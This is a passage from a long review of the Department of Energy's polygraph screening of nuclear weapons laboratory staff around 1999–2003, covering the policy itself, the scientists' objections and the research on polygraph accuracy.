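Congress also required a question about "deliberate damage to or malicious misuse of" government information or defense systems. Pincus took this as a reference to Lee, though the department's rule already covered the topic. The question might not have caught Lee, because if he believed he was making backups, he could have denied malicious misuse without lying.

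### The December 1999 rule

The Department of Energy published its rule on December 17, 1999, after four public hearings and 105 written comments. Many commenters thought polygraph screening had no scientific basis. The department answered that Congress had now made the program mandatory, so the department could no longer drop it on those grounds. This reply was fair for the programs that Congress had named, but the department also applied it to groups it had chosen to add.

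The rule covered eight groups of positions. Besides the two that Congress had named, they were:

- counterintelligence staff
- intelligence staff
- people with nuclear explosive duties
- people with access to designated information on how nuclear weapons are designed and operated
- staff who inspected the department's security
- staff of its security and emergency office

Everyone in these groups was liable to a test every five years and to unscheduled ones in between.

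The department had first described the tests as "voluntary", but it removed the word after many people pointed out the consequences of refusing. If someone refused a test that the law required, the department had to deny an applicant the position or take an employee off the work in question. It could decide whether to do so if only the rule required the test. Refusing did not cause anyone to lose a security clearance, and the department could not note the refusal in a federal employee's personnel file. The department promised to look for other work within commuting distance, but if a person's skills were useful only in the program closed to them, it might have no reasonable option except dismissal.

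After the test and any follow-up, the counterintelligence office weighed the polygraph results together with the person's security file and recommended whether to allow access. The department could not take an "adverse personnel action" solely because of a polygraph result. Congress had required a similar but looser safeguard, which allowed such action once the department had made "reasonable efforts" to check the person's answer by other means. For federal employees, the department defined an adverse action as removal, a long suspension, a short furlough, or a cut in grade or pay. The definition did not include losing access to classified work, although that could effectively end a weapons designer's job. A poor polygraph result could count towards a decision to deny access as long as the evaluation also considered other information.

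The polygraph could also help people get access sooner. Under the Accelerated Access Authorization Program, the department gave interim clearances based on a polygraph, a drug test, a psychological assessment and a check of government records. Anyone who refused the polygraph went back to the slower standard process. Accelerated access was the riskiest use of the test, because a spy who passed could start reading classified material before the standard process was finished.

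### The department's reasons

The department gave three reasons for the program. Testing would deter people from disclosing secrets and would reveal disclosures early enough to limit the damage. It would speed up interim clearances. It would also let employees under suspicion clear themselves quickly by asking for a test. Lee's case cast doubt on the third reason, since he had lost his access the day after he passed a test.

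People who commented on the rule proposed alternatives such as more frequent background investigations, spot checks at the gates and better computer security. The department replied that many of these would intrude more on employees' lives than an occasional polygraph, and that a background investigation shows only how other people see an employee, while a polygraph gives an "internal view". It saw no need to spend more on external security, saying its systems were already among the best in the federal government. But six months earlier, PFIAB had called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and its failures to enforce computer security "particularly egregious". Lee's copying was one such failure, and tighter control of the computers would have addressed it directly.

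Only the first of the three reasons later received a thorough scientific review, which dealt mainly with detection. The National Research Council examined 57 studies of specific-incident tests and concluded that polygraph screening was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on, though it accepted that screening could have some deterrent value. Douglas Hinckley, whom the 1999 rule lists as a contact in the department's counterintelligence office, said that the tests don't catch spies but might deter them, according to a November 2000 news story that FAS (2000) reposted.

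No study seems to have examined the other two reasons separately, but both depend on the test's accuracy. An interim clearance is safe only if spies rarely pass. A test taken at an employee's request can clear an innocent person only if innocent people rarely fail and the department believes a passing result.

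## The weapons scientists' objections

Staff at the weapons laboratories began protesting months before the Energy Department published its polygraph rule in December 1999. Many of the protesters thought the test was worthless and insulting, and they warned that it would drive good scientists away. After the protests, the department cut the number of people it planned to test from 3,000 to about 800, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress soon reversed the cut.

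### Hearings, petitions and buttons

In August 1999 John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, used the laboratory's website to answer employees' questions about the polygraph. He wrote that the issue had "created great anxiety within the laboratory" and would probably make it much harder to keep staff and attract new people. Some employees had already said they would refuse the test. The department was promising other work to anyone who refused, but Browne admitted that he could not find unclassified jobs for thousands of people.

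Steven Aftergood, who ran the project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, quoted these answers at one of the department's public hearings that September (*Statement of Steven Aftergood on the proposed DOE Polygraph Examination Regulation*, 1999). He argued that the plan made no sense whether or not the polygraph worked. If it worked, the department should also ask lifestyle questions, because a laboratory is more likely to employ people with drug or money problems than spies. If it did not, the department should not let suspects clear themselves with it, because a real spy would have the strongest reason to learn how to beat it. He also pointed out that congressional staff could see the same secrets without taking a test.

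In his dilemma, Aftergood treats accuracy as all or nothing, but a moderately accurate test could be worth using for one purpose and not another. His warning about suspects still holds for any test that a spy has a fair chance of passing.

At Los Alamos, roughly half the employees of X Division, the weapons design division, signed a petition against the policy (McKee 2000, *$860,000 DOE Study to Evaluate Polygraphs*, Albuquerque Journal). The petition told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson that "the vast majority of X-Division employees cannot justly be subjected to polygraphing" (Loeb 2000, *Putting More Energy into Counterintelligence*, Washington Post). Another Los Alamos employee, James Munroe, called the December rule "a fearful and Orwellian document" in a critique that FAS lists. Livermore employees wore buttons reading "Just Say No to the Polygraph". Some protesters also drew on the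 work of George Maschke, an Army reserve captain who had failed a polygraph when he applied to become an FBI agent. The FBI had concluded that he was lying when he denied passing on classified information. Maschke exchanged e-mails with many people at the laboratories, and many of them had read his critique of the Energy Department's test.

New Mexico's two senators took up the scientists' cause. Pete Domenici, a Republican, wrote to Richardson in August 1999 that false positives could overload any system for handling them, and that the department should have complete plans for them before it tested large numbers of people. His letter appears in Sandia's *Polygraphs and Security* (1999), a study by the laboratory's senior scientists. Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, said the proposed rule was not based on sound science, and in October introduced an amendment calling for the National Academy of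 Sciences to study polygraph screening. In the House, Ellen Tauscher, whose California district included Livermore, called for a moratorium on the tests.

In December 2000 the department agreed to pay $860,000 for the 18-month study Bingaman had sought, which became the National Academies review. Aftergood told McKee that officials probably wanted Congress to repeal or reduce the requirement, and that a skeptical study would give them leverage.

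### The missing hard drives

Los Alamos lost two computer hard drives in the spring of 2000, and investigators used the polygraph to try to find out what had happened. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which would disable a terrorist's nuclear device. The drives held diagrams and other details of American, French, Russian and Chinese weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. Staff had last seen them at an inventory on April 7. On May 7, with a wildfire approaching, two members of the team went to the vault to rescue the equipment and found the drives gone. They waited 24 days before telling their superiors.

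Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000) reports that the department's security chief, Eugene Habiger, announced polygraph interviews for 28 people who could enter the vault alone and 57 who could enter it with an escort. Route Fifty's *Los Alamos stumbles again on security* (2000) reports that a first round of interviews had turned up nothing, and puts the number of people facing the FBI's polygraph at 83.

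On June 16 the drives turned up behind a photocopier in X Division, in an area investigators had already searched twice. Three days later Richardson said that the FBI was concentrating on a few people who had taken polygraph tests and made contradictory statements about where the drives had been (Kestenbaum, 2000, *Missing Hard Drives Found at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, National Public Radio).

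These were specific-incident tests, which even the program's critics generally accepted. They apparently helped the FBI narrow its search, although Richardson's account suggests that what people said helped, rather than their charts. The case was still unsolved in September, when former senator Howard Baker and former representative Lee Hamilton finished a review for Richardson. In *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, Baker and Hamilton (2000) wrote that they did not know whether the drives had been lost or stolen, or what had happened to them while they were missing. They had chosen not to interview the people under suspicion.

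The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* offers an explanation for why nobody had come forward: once employees fear prison for a security mistake, any hope that people will volunteer information "is annihilated". The article also includes one scientist's suggestion that the government offer an amnesty if it wanted the truth about the drives.

The House responded to the loss by voting to dock the pay of any Los Alamos employee who refused a polygraph, according to Loeb. In June Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, asked the department's counterintelligence chief, Edward Curran, for documentation of resistance to the polygraph at the laboratories. A Livermore scientist then asked in a widely circulated e-mail whether the people who had signed the petition would end up on a list of "resisters", and some opponents may have kept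 quiet after that.

### The Sandia study

The most careful statement of the scientists' case came from Sandia in October 1999. The laboratory's director, C. Paul Robinson, had asked its senior scientists and engineers for advice, admitting that he did not know what position management should take. Nine of them, including Alan Zelicoff, reviewed the published research. They accepted that a well-controlled specific-incident test could be about 90 percent accurate, but they found "no scientific or programmatic justification" for screening employees and thought screening would probably make the country less secure.

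According to the most common theory, a polygraph measures the fear of detection, so a liar who doesn't believe the machine can catch him may not react. Sandia's seniors thought people with little technical training might believe in the machine, but laboratory employees, who typically had graduate degrees in the physical sciences, would be much harder to convince.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A physicist who thinks the polygraph is nonsense may still fear the examiner, who can put a career at risk whether or not the instrument works. The developers of the department's own test also explained it in terms of attention, not fear. The argument does count heavily against another use of the polygraph, frightening people into behaving well or admitting wrongdoing. Oak Ridge employees who returned tools before their tests presumably believed the polygraph would expose them.

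The seniors also objected to the department's plan to keep failures rare, with a target of about 2 percent, which would also help spies pass. They thought a spy who passed would be more dangerous than one who had never taken the test. He might get a quick interim clearance or use a test to clear himself of suspicion, and security officers might relax their other checks. The laboratory also could not count such cases, since a spy who passed would look like any loyal employee until he was exposed in some other way.

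Innocent people who failed would be in trouble even if the department eventually cleared them, because nobody can prove that they have never spied. The department planned to move some people from classified to unclassified work, but the seniors doubted that this would protect careers in such a specialized field. They also wanted to know whether people would lose their access during an evaluation, who would decide, and what would count besides the charts. The December rule answered only some of these questions.

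The seniors also asked how the department, which would have to hire many more examiners, would weed out the biased ones, since people who discriminate tend to believe they are right to do so. They wanted the department to find out whether the procedure was more threatening to particular ethnic groups, age groups or genders, and to publish figures on failures, refusals and inconclusive results. The request was pointed because Wen Ho Lee was then the best-known person to have failed a laboratory polygraph.

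The seniors also expected the tests to damage recruiting. They predicted that some employees would fail, others would refuse on principle, and talented people would choose to work elsewhere, so the quality of the technical staff would decline over time. They cited a survey in which Sandia employees had raised similar concerns.

Finally, they wanted the department to judge the polygraph as one part of a security system, and to ask what it would add to the rest and at what cost. They thought the existing parts needed attention first. Under the Atomic Energy Commission, the FBI had investigated every employee and contractor, but by 1999 investigators without clearances were doing the background checks. The seniors accepted that no system can stop people from memorizing documents and writing them down at home. They thought a good system would keep a single insider from stealing "the whole store"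 by limiting each person's access to what the job required and preventing anyone from expanding that access through the computer network. They also suggested "red teams", groups that attack a system to find its weak points.

In this part of the study, the seniors held the polygraph to a standard that their own proposals had not met. They wanted measured costs and benefits, yet they admitted that the reliability of the existing system was hard to quantify, and they gave no figures for how many spies better background checks would catch. Their case for limiting access is stronger because it does not depend on being able to tell a spy from a loyal employee.

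### Curran and the Redmond Panel

The program's defenders claimed little more for the polygraph's accuracy than its critics did. "I have a level of confidence in the polygraph, not a high level," Curran said in Government Executive's *Agencies, employees spar over lie detector tests*. He agreed that the test was not scientific, but said that it was only one factor in deciding who got access to secrets and that good examiners were key. David Renzelman, who managed the department's polygraph program, called it the best in the government.

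Curran's strongest reply to the Sandia study was that, by July 2000, 600 laboratory scientists had taken the test "without one false positive result", he said. The seniors had warned that examiners might label 10 to 50 percent of the people they tested as security risks. If Curran was right, that forecast was much too high for the test as the department ran it. But the seniors had also feared a test that almost everyone would pass, and Curran's figure doesn't show how many spies would have passed too.

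The fullest case for the polygraph came from a team that the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence sent to inspect counterintelligence at the laboratories. Paul Redmond, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, served on the team with one staff member from each party. The committee's *Report of the Redmond Panel* (2000) calls the polygraph "an essential element" of a counterintelligence program, but acknowledges that scientists are most comfortable with precise and reliable techniques and that the polygraph "does not meet this standard".

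The panel cited no study or spy case to show that the polygraph was essential, so this part of its report rests on Redmond's experience. Its account of the laboratories is more valuable. The panel found attitudes ranging from "cautiously and rationally negative to emotionally and irrationally negative". It thought many scientists considered themselves too special to be tested. But it shared their concern about what would happen to people who failed, and expected a significant number of false positives. Employees told the panel that nobody had ever tried polygraph testing on this scale. The panel, apparently unaware of the Oak Ridge program, agreed that no government organization had ever put so many existing clearances at risk in this way.

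The panel blamed much of the hostility on the department's headquarters, which had kept changing its policy, had not consulted the laboratories' managers, and had at first exempted political appointees. Representative Heather Wilson of New Mexico, who generally supported polygraphs, told Government Executive that the department had acted for public relations rather than security. The panel wanted laboratory managers to help choose who took the test, because they knew which secrets most needed protecting and could win over their staff. It believed the polygraph would not work until the people taking it accepted it.

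Curran called this advice "most illogical". He said the Energy Secretary should not have to ask the laboratories "Mother, May I" before protecting national secrets.

The panel's best argument against the scientists was a comparison with the National Security Agency, which employs world-class mathematicians and tests them by polygraph. The panel attributed the agency's success to its mathematicians knowing about the polygraph from the day they start. Gifted technical people will evidently work under such a regime, but mathematicians who object to polygraphs can decline to join the agency, whereas the weapons laboratories were imposing the test on people who had taken their jobs without it. The comparison suggests that the resentment might have faded as new people replaced the old staff, but it doesn't show how many good applicants the agency loses.

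The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's report also contains a fact that supports the Sandia seniors. In 1994 the department's own inspectors discovered that nothing at Los Alamos prevented people from moving classified data onto unclassified computers, which is how Lee copied weapons codes. The inspectors reported the problem to the department and to Congress, but nobody fixed it.

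### Morale, hiring and departures

The evidence that the program hurt morale is good. The Redmond Panel favored the polygraph but still found that hostility to the test had damaged the laboratories' whole counterintelligence effort. Zelicoff, an opponent, spoke of "a palpable sense of decline in morale". It is harder to say how much of the decline was due to the polygraph. Baker and Hamilton described morale and productivity at Los Alamos as devastated, but in a passage quoted by the American Institute of Physics, they attributed this to the combined effects of the Lee affair, the wildfire and the missing drives. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Hamre, who led a later commission on science and security at the department, blamed the security crackdown as a whole.

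Much of what people said about departures was prediction, and many people who angrily threaten to leave over a new rule end up staying. Browne expected trouble with retention before the testing was fully under way. Employees told the Redmond Panel that "the stock options of Silicon Valley beckon", and several believed many scientists would quit. Domenici later said many employees had told him they were unsure about staying in national security work.

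By November 2000, Aftergood had written in *Science* that the policy had already caused some of the country's most gifted scientists to leave and made it harder to recruit young ones. Stroh (2000) reported the claim in the *Baltimore Sun* article *Are polygraph tests lying to us?* but gave no names or numbers to support it.

The most concrete hiring evidence comes from Jim Danneskiold, a Los Alamos spokesman, who told The Christian Science Monitor in September 2000 that the number and quality of applicants had not fallen, but more people were turning down job offers. The laboratory had almost stopped getting acceptances from Asian and Asian American candidates for its most prestigious positions. Its main computer science group was also losing people to better-paid jobs in the private sector.

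Danneskiold did not single out the polygraph, and each of these changes has other explanations. Asian American scientists had just watched the government hold Lee in solitary confinement for months. Computer scientists could earn far more elsewhere during the technology boom. A senior department official cynically asked the Redmond Panel what difference the polygraph would make when recruiting was already so hard. The department could have tested the scientists' claim by comparing resignations among people who had to take the polygraph with resignations among similar colleagues who did not, but it seems never to have published such a comparison.

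The most direct evidence of the tests' effect on staffing came from the Department of Energy's deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, at a Senate hearing in September 2003. He knew of "a couple of instances" in which people had chosen other work within the weapons complex because they did not want to take a polygraph, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003). He assumed that others had turned down jobs with the department for the same reason, but he did not think the tests had left the laboratories without the talent they needed.

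McSlarrow had some reason to play the problem down, since he was defending a program he meant to keep in a smaller form. Even so, a couple of people moving to other jobs is far fewer than the exodus the scientists had predicted. The laboratories probably lost some good people because of the tests, but nobody has shown that they lost many. Losing even a few could have mattered in specialties where replacements were hard to find.

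Bingaman told McSlarrow that the polygraph probably kept as many people from working at the laboratories as it kept spies from applying, though he admitted he had no scientific basis for this. He also asked whether McSlarrow had looked at the Atomic Energy Commission's reasons for ending polygraph screening in 1953, and McSlarrow said he had not.

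## What studies show about polygraph accuracy

The weapons scientists and the Energy Department disagreed partly about how often polygraph tests are right, which research ought to be able to establish. By 2000 the federal government had been giving these tests for more than half a century and still had little idea how accurate they were.

The Defense Department had known about this gap for decades. In 1962 Jesse Orlansky of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, visited organizations that used the polygraph and looked for evidence that it worked. The declassified version of his secret report is *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964). He put the number of Defense Department tests at about 200,000 in ten years but found no objective data on how well they had worked. Nearly all examiners believed in the method, but he could not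 tell how much the polygraph added to an ordinary interview.

*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, a 1983 study by Congress's technology advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, found some evidence for using polygraph tests in criminal investigations but "very little research or scientific evidence" for using them in screening, according to a passage that Sandia's senior scientists quoted in 1999. The study also pointed out that the risk of failing innocent people is highest in screening, because so few of the people tested are guilty.

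A National Academies committee chaired by Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the research on the validity and reliability of polygraph tests, particularly for security screening. It concentrated on validity because a test can give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

### How the review chose its studies

The committee's search turned up 217 research reports on 194 separate studies. As the National Research Council describes, it then applied six conditions:

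- The researchers described the examination well enough for others to repeat it.
- They established the truth independently of the polygraph.
- Both guilty and innocent people took the test.
- The results were detailed enough to calculate accuracy.
- The people who scored the charts did not know who was guilty.
- In experiments, the researchers assigned people to the guilty and innocent groups properly.

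These requirements are modest, but only 57 of the 194 studies met them and had usable data. Most of the 57 were still weak. Committee members rated them from 1 (best) to 5, and only 18 percent scored 2 or better for sound design and only 9 percent for relevance to real polygraph testing. Few were good enough to have won a grant from the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health.

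All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, usually staged crimes. The committee would have preferred research on screening, but there was almost none. One reason is that nobody can say for certain which employees of a weapons laboratory have betrayed secrets, whereas an experimenter who tells a volunteer to steal a document knows that the volunteer is guilty. Experimenters can also make sure they have enough guilty people to study. In specific-incident research, often about half of the people tested are guilty, and the share is almost always above 20 percent.

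### The accuracy figures

The 57 studies produced 59 sets of data. The National Research Council reports these results:

| | Laboratory studies | Field studies |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets | 52 | 7 |
| Examinations | 3,099 | 582 |
| Median accuracy index | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Spread of the index | 0.81 to 0.91 (middle half) | 0.711 to 0.999 (full range) |

The index differs from the percentage of correct results. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow two bell curves of equal width, a test with a balanced cutoff correctly classifies about 73 percent of each group at an index of 0.81, 78 percent at 0.86 and 83 percent at 0.91. If the examiner instead sets the cutoff so that only 10 percent of truthful people fail, a test with an index of 0.86 catches about 60 percent of the liars.

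Accuracy varied widely between studies. Among studies in which about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 percent. Small samples explain some of this variation, since half of the laboratory data sets covered 48 people or fewer. The committee looked for other explanations and found little. Concealed-information tests had a slightly higher median than comparison-question tests, 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference could have been due to chance.

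Polygraph accuracy also did not seem to be improving. Some examiners told the National Research Council committee that older studies underestimated current accuracy because technique had improved. The committee found a median accuracy index of 0.94 in data sets from before 1980, 0.86 in those from the 1980s and 0.85 in later ones. Stricter research methods could produce this decline even if the tests stayed the same, but the trend for comparison-question tests looked similar in the better-designed laboratory studies.

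These figures are close to much earlier estimates. A psychologist who surveyed the evidence in 1941 predicted that highly competent examiners would be right about 80 percent of the time, according to Orlansky. The experts who advised the Atomic Energy Commission about Oak Ridge guessed 75 percent.

A National Research Council committee concluded that specific-incident polygraph tests can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". This finding applied to people like those in the studies, who had no training in beating the test. The committee judged that accuracy in screening was "almost certainly lower". Because spies are so rare, even a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 would force an agency to choose between missing most of them and failing many loyal employees.

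### Why the figures are probably too high

The National Research Council expected the polygraph to be less accurate in the field than in laboratory studies. New medical tests usually do worse in ordinary use than in early trials, where experts try them on clear-cut cases under good conditions. Laboratory polygraph examiners tend to be better trained than those in the field, and their equipment is better maintained. They also test people soon after a mock crime, before anyone has forgotten it or stopped caring about it.

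Laboratory volunteers also have little to lose, and this could bias the results in either direction. If liars react more strongly when their careers are at stake, laboratory studies understate the polygraph's accuracy. If innocent people also react more strongly because they fear a false accusation, the studies overstate it. The committee found too little data to decide between these possibilities. Only one of the laboratory experiments it reviewed had consequences that mattered to participants outside the laboratory, and that experiment was too small to be useful.

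Field studies involve real suspects with real reasons to worry, but the researchers have to find out who was guilty. They usually rely on confessions, and suspects who fail a polygraph are more likely to confess. The National Research Council shows how much difference this could make with an imaginary city that has 300 guilty suspects:

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
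| Guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Share who confess | 30% | 10% | |
| Confessed suspects | 60 | 10 | 70 |

Suppose 200 of 300 guilty suspects fail the polygraph, a detection rate of 67 percent. If a researcher can study only the 70 who confessed, and 60 of those failed, the study will report a rate of 86 percent. It leaves out the other 230 guilty suspects, including 90 who passed. If the true rate were 80 percent, the same method would give 92 percent.

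Field examiners also usually know something about the case before the test. An examiner who expects a suspect to be guilty may conduct the test in a way that produces a guilty result. Having someone else score the charts later does not solve this problem, because the examiner's manner may already have affected the suspect's reactions.

The field study with a nearly perfect index of 0.999 shows why the committee gave little weight to extreme results. It was the doctoral dissertation of a polygraph company's president, who had tested a technique he invented. According to the National Research Council, the study covered 122 tests from criminal investigations and reported seven inconclusive results and no errors.

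Conflicts of interest were common in polygraph research. The Defense Department's polygraph institute funded research while also training examiners and developing new uses for the test. The committee heard but did not investigate reports that agencies had suppressed findings and removed researchers from their posts. Two agencies did not give the committee unclassified studies it had requested. However, the committee found that studies funded by polygraph agencies did not report higher accuracy than other studies. This is evidence against a simple funding bias in the available studies, but the comparison could not account for studies that were never released.

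Sandia's senior scientists had asked whether some ethnic groups fared worse on the test than others, but the committee could not answer. In a set of 1,141 examinations from the Defense Department's training classes, false positives were significantly more common among truthful African Americans than truthful white people, but no research report on these data existed. A later set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference. The committee thought researchers had barely studied the question.

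The committee also found reason to worry that deliberate efforts to beat the test, called countermeasures, could make it less accurate, especially when a foreign intelligence service has prepared the person taking it.

The National Research Council thought an accuracy index of 0.81 to 0.91 was too high even for specific-incident tests by trained examiners, but it could not say by how much. It saw no justification for relying on an index of 0.90 or more in practice, and many committee members would have set the limit considerably lower.

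### Simulated spies

Some Defense Department researchers tried to study security screening, using volunteers who pretended to be spies or saboteurs. An Army intelligence group ran an early simulation. Barland (2012) wrote it up in *Validation and Screening Study of CI Screening Test* during two weeks of reserve duty in 1981. The Army's own examiners had designed the study, recruited the subjects and run every examination before he arrived.

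In 1989 Gordon Barland, Charles Honts and Steven Barger published a simulation of polygraph screening in which examiners from four government agencies each used their own agency's test. The examiners correctly identified 97.2 percent of the innocent volunteers but only 33.7 percent of the guilty ones, according to the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. Examiners using the counterintelligence test with probable-lie questions correctly identified 8 percent of the guilty volunteers.

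The institute considered these numbers too low because of how the researchers had counted. When a guilty volunteer failed but did not confess, the examiner gave another test, and if the volunteer passed that one, the researchers recorded a miss. The institute suggested that volunteers might react less once they knew they had been caught. But the researchers had chosen this procedure because it resembled agencies' real screening, so if questioning and retesting turn a correct result into a wrong one, real screening has that weakness too.

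When a person reacts to one question on a test that covers several topics, examiners often give a further test on that topic alone. After another experiment, the same team concluded in *The Detection of Deception for Multiple Issues* (Barland, Honts and Barger, 1990) that this practice can produce misleading results.

These findings prompted the institute to develop the Test for Espionage and Sabotage (TES). Sheila Reed, who led the research, briefed officials on the work in *A New Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Examination for Security Screening* (1994). She wrote that no research supported the screening format the government was then using. The Defense Department had reported almost 18,000 screening examinations in fiscal 1993.

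Reed's team ran its experiments at Fort McClellan, Alabama. In the first, an employment agency recruited 306 local people for $30 each. About a third of them committed a mock offense:

- **Espionage:** one volunteer stole a classified document and gave it to another, who put it in a parked car.
- **Sabotage:** a volunteer stole a document or computer disk and destroyed it with a shredder or scissors.
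- **Unauthorized contact:** a volunteer met a "German agent" in a car, who asked for classified information.
- **Unauthorized disclosure:** a man who seemed to be fixing a window screen tried to get a volunteer to talk about a classified briefing.

Each guilty volunteer also received $100 for the crime and had to return it afterwards. Eighteen Air Force and Army examiners, who did not know who was guilty, then gave each person the TES or one of two older formats. The questions covered only offenses "during this project".

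The institute repeated the experiment with 88 new volunteers and only the TES, and published the results in the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute's *Psychophysiological Detection of Deception Accuracy Rates Obtained Using the Test for Espionage* (1995). A larger study followed, with 304 volunteers, six mock crimes and questions closer to those in real tests. Reed, in *Test of Espionage and Sabotage (TES) Expansion and Validation Study*, summarizes it. Leaving out inconclusive tests, the three experiments gave these results:

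| Experiment and format | Guilty people who failed | Innocent people who passed | Innocent people who passed, counting those excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306 volunteers, older format, probable-lie questions | 55.6% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 306 volunteers, older format, directed-lie questions | 58.6% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| 306 volunteers, TES | 83.3% | 88.9% | 81.4% |
| 88 volunteers, TES | 83.3% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
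| 304 volunteers, TES | 77.9% | 84.8% | about 79% (estimate) |

Sandia's seniors took their figures from the experiment with 306 volunteers. They wrote that screening tests were 55.6 to 83.3 percent accurate and that the lower figure was not much better than chance. They misread the lower figure, which is the share of guilty people whom the older probable-lie format caught. Only about 5 percent of innocent people failed that test, whereas flipping a coin would fail half of the innocent people along with half of the guilty ones.

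The last column of the table matters because of how the institute treated innocent people who failed. An examiner asked them whether anything in their lives explained the reaction. If two other examiners accepted the explanation, the researchers removed the person from the main results. Reed gives the example of a college student whose father was a high-ranking officer at Fort McClellan. The student's Romanian roommate kept asking about the fort's operations and wanted help getting in, so the student reacted to the questions about disclosure and foreign contacts.

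That student is the kind of person who would fail a real screening test even though he was loyal. An agency that tested him would have to investigate his significant response and could not remove him from the statistics. Guilty volunteers had instructions to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so nobody looked for an innocent explanation of their reactions. The National Research Council objected that this procedure made the test look more accurate than it was.

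With the excluded people restored, the first experiment doesn't clearly show that the TES was better than the older probable-lie format at telling guilty people from innocent ones. The TES caught 83 percent of guilty people and failed 19 percent of innocent ones, while the older format caught 56 percent and failed 5 percent. On the bell-curve assumption, both pairs of figures correspond to an accuracy index of about 0.90, so the TES may simply have had a cutoff that failed more people in both groups. The comparison is rough because each format had only about 30 guilty volunteers. When the institute repeated the experiment, the TES did much better with innocent people.

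Of the three studies, only the one with 304 volunteers met the committee's six conditions. The National Research Council calculated an index of 0.90 for it. The council seems to have switched the two percentages, giving 85 percent for the guilty and 78 percent for the innocent, but this does not change the index.

In several of the simulations, examiners did no better than chance at identifying which question a guilty person had lied about. An examiner who follows up on the wrong question may get an admission of a minor fault, accept it as the explanation, and never ask about the serious offense.

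The committee saw unfinished reports on two more of the institute's screening studies, from 1997 and 2001, which did little to change its view. Simulations like these leave out most of what makes screening hard. The guilty volunteers had been told to commit one memorable offense that day, so they had none of the doubts a real employee might have about what counts as a violation. About a third of the volunteers were guilty, and the researchers did not try to induce fear or guilt.

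### The airport applicants

The committee found only one study of accuracy in real screening. Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998) examined 769 polygraph tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The questions covered bankruptcy, traffic and felony convictions, and marijuana use in the past 30 days. The researchers compared the results with public records and urine tests, though in some cases they relied on confessions. The accuracy index was 0.81, lower than in three-quarters of the studies the committee used for its estimates.

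The figure of 0.81 is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy of security screening. Unlike most security violations, a felony conviction is a definite event that an applicant is unlikely to forget. More than three-quarters of the applicants lied in answer to at least one question, whereas very few people at a weapons laboratory are spies. The examiners also scored the charts by impression, so other examiners might get different results. The committee left the study out of its main calculations for that reason. The National Research Council guessed that other kinds of security screening would be less accurate.

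The committee did not find even indirect evidence that the polygraph can predict how an applicant will behave once hired.

Better research would be difficult but possible. The National Research Council, which found no field experiments in the literature, suggested sending actors to real examiners as applicants for sensitive jobs, with some of them instructed to lie. Agencies could also give some employees the normal TES and others a sham version in which the examiner sees someone else's chart. If the sham test caught as many violators, the polygraph would be adding nothing to detection. The council also proposed having examiners score a mix of old charts, some from ordinary employees and some from spies caught by other means.

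### The examiners' reply

Polygraph examiners have usually claimed much higher accuracy. Sandia's seniors cited a summary of more than 2,000 specific-incident cases from the 1980s in which examiners were right 98 percent of the time. In the same summary, evaluators who scored the charts without taking part in the examination were right in 90 percent of more than 900 cases.

The 98 percent figure is probably inflated by what the original examiners knew about the cases. An examiner who was in the room may have read the case file, watched the suspect and heard a confession, any of which can lead to the right answer without the polygraph. In the experiment with 306 volunteers, where examiners had no case file to read, the original examiners did only slightly better than the blind scorers. With the TES, the original examiners identified 83.3 percent of the guilty volunteers and the blind scorers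 81.0 percent, according to the Department of Defense Polygraph Institute.

The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, gave more cautious estimates in its 2011 review of the research, putting the accuracy of techniques it considered validated at 85 to 89 percent. These figures are close to those in the National Academies review, and for tests about specific incidents they may not be much too high. However, such percentages usually exclude inconclusive tests, and the field cases behind them often depend on confessions.

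The review does not confirm an accuracy of 90 percent or more, although some supporters say it does. They may be reading the median index of 0.89 in the field studies as 89 percent correct, when it corresponds to about 81 percent with a balanced cutoff. The committee also thought the field studies exaggerated accuracy, and it refused to apply their results to screening.

A 2021 meta-analysis gives supporters a better argument. It pooled earlier results from 138 data sets on comparison-question tests. The correlation between test results and the truth was 0.69, counting inconclusive tests, and the accuracy index was about 0.91. The researchers found no sign that unfavorable studies had gone unpublished. They also found that the tests worked better when people had stronger motives to pass, and concluded that laboratory results carry over to real cases.

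These findings answer some of the committee's doubts, particularly about stakes. But an index of 0.91 corresponds to an error rate of about 17 percent for both liars and truthful people, and it lies at the top of the range the committee had reported. A check for unpublished studies also can't detect cases missing from the published ones. In the imaginary city, pooling more studies wouldn't help, because every study would leave out the 230 suspects who never confessed. The researchers acknowledged limits in the field research and problems in the profession that lower accuracy in practice.

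### Later reviews

*Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018), by the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, examined the research published since the National Academies review. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little, that the review's main conclusions still held, and that supporters of the polygraph had misrepresented those conclusions. They thought that the comparison-question test does better than chance, but that its error rate remains unknown.

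Iacono had been writing about the bias from confessions since at least 1991, so he was hardly neutral. But researchers on the other side often have ties to the polygraph profession, and neither group's interests determine whether its arguments are right. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) continued the dispute in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*, a reply to Ginton's newer attempt to estimate the test's accuracy.

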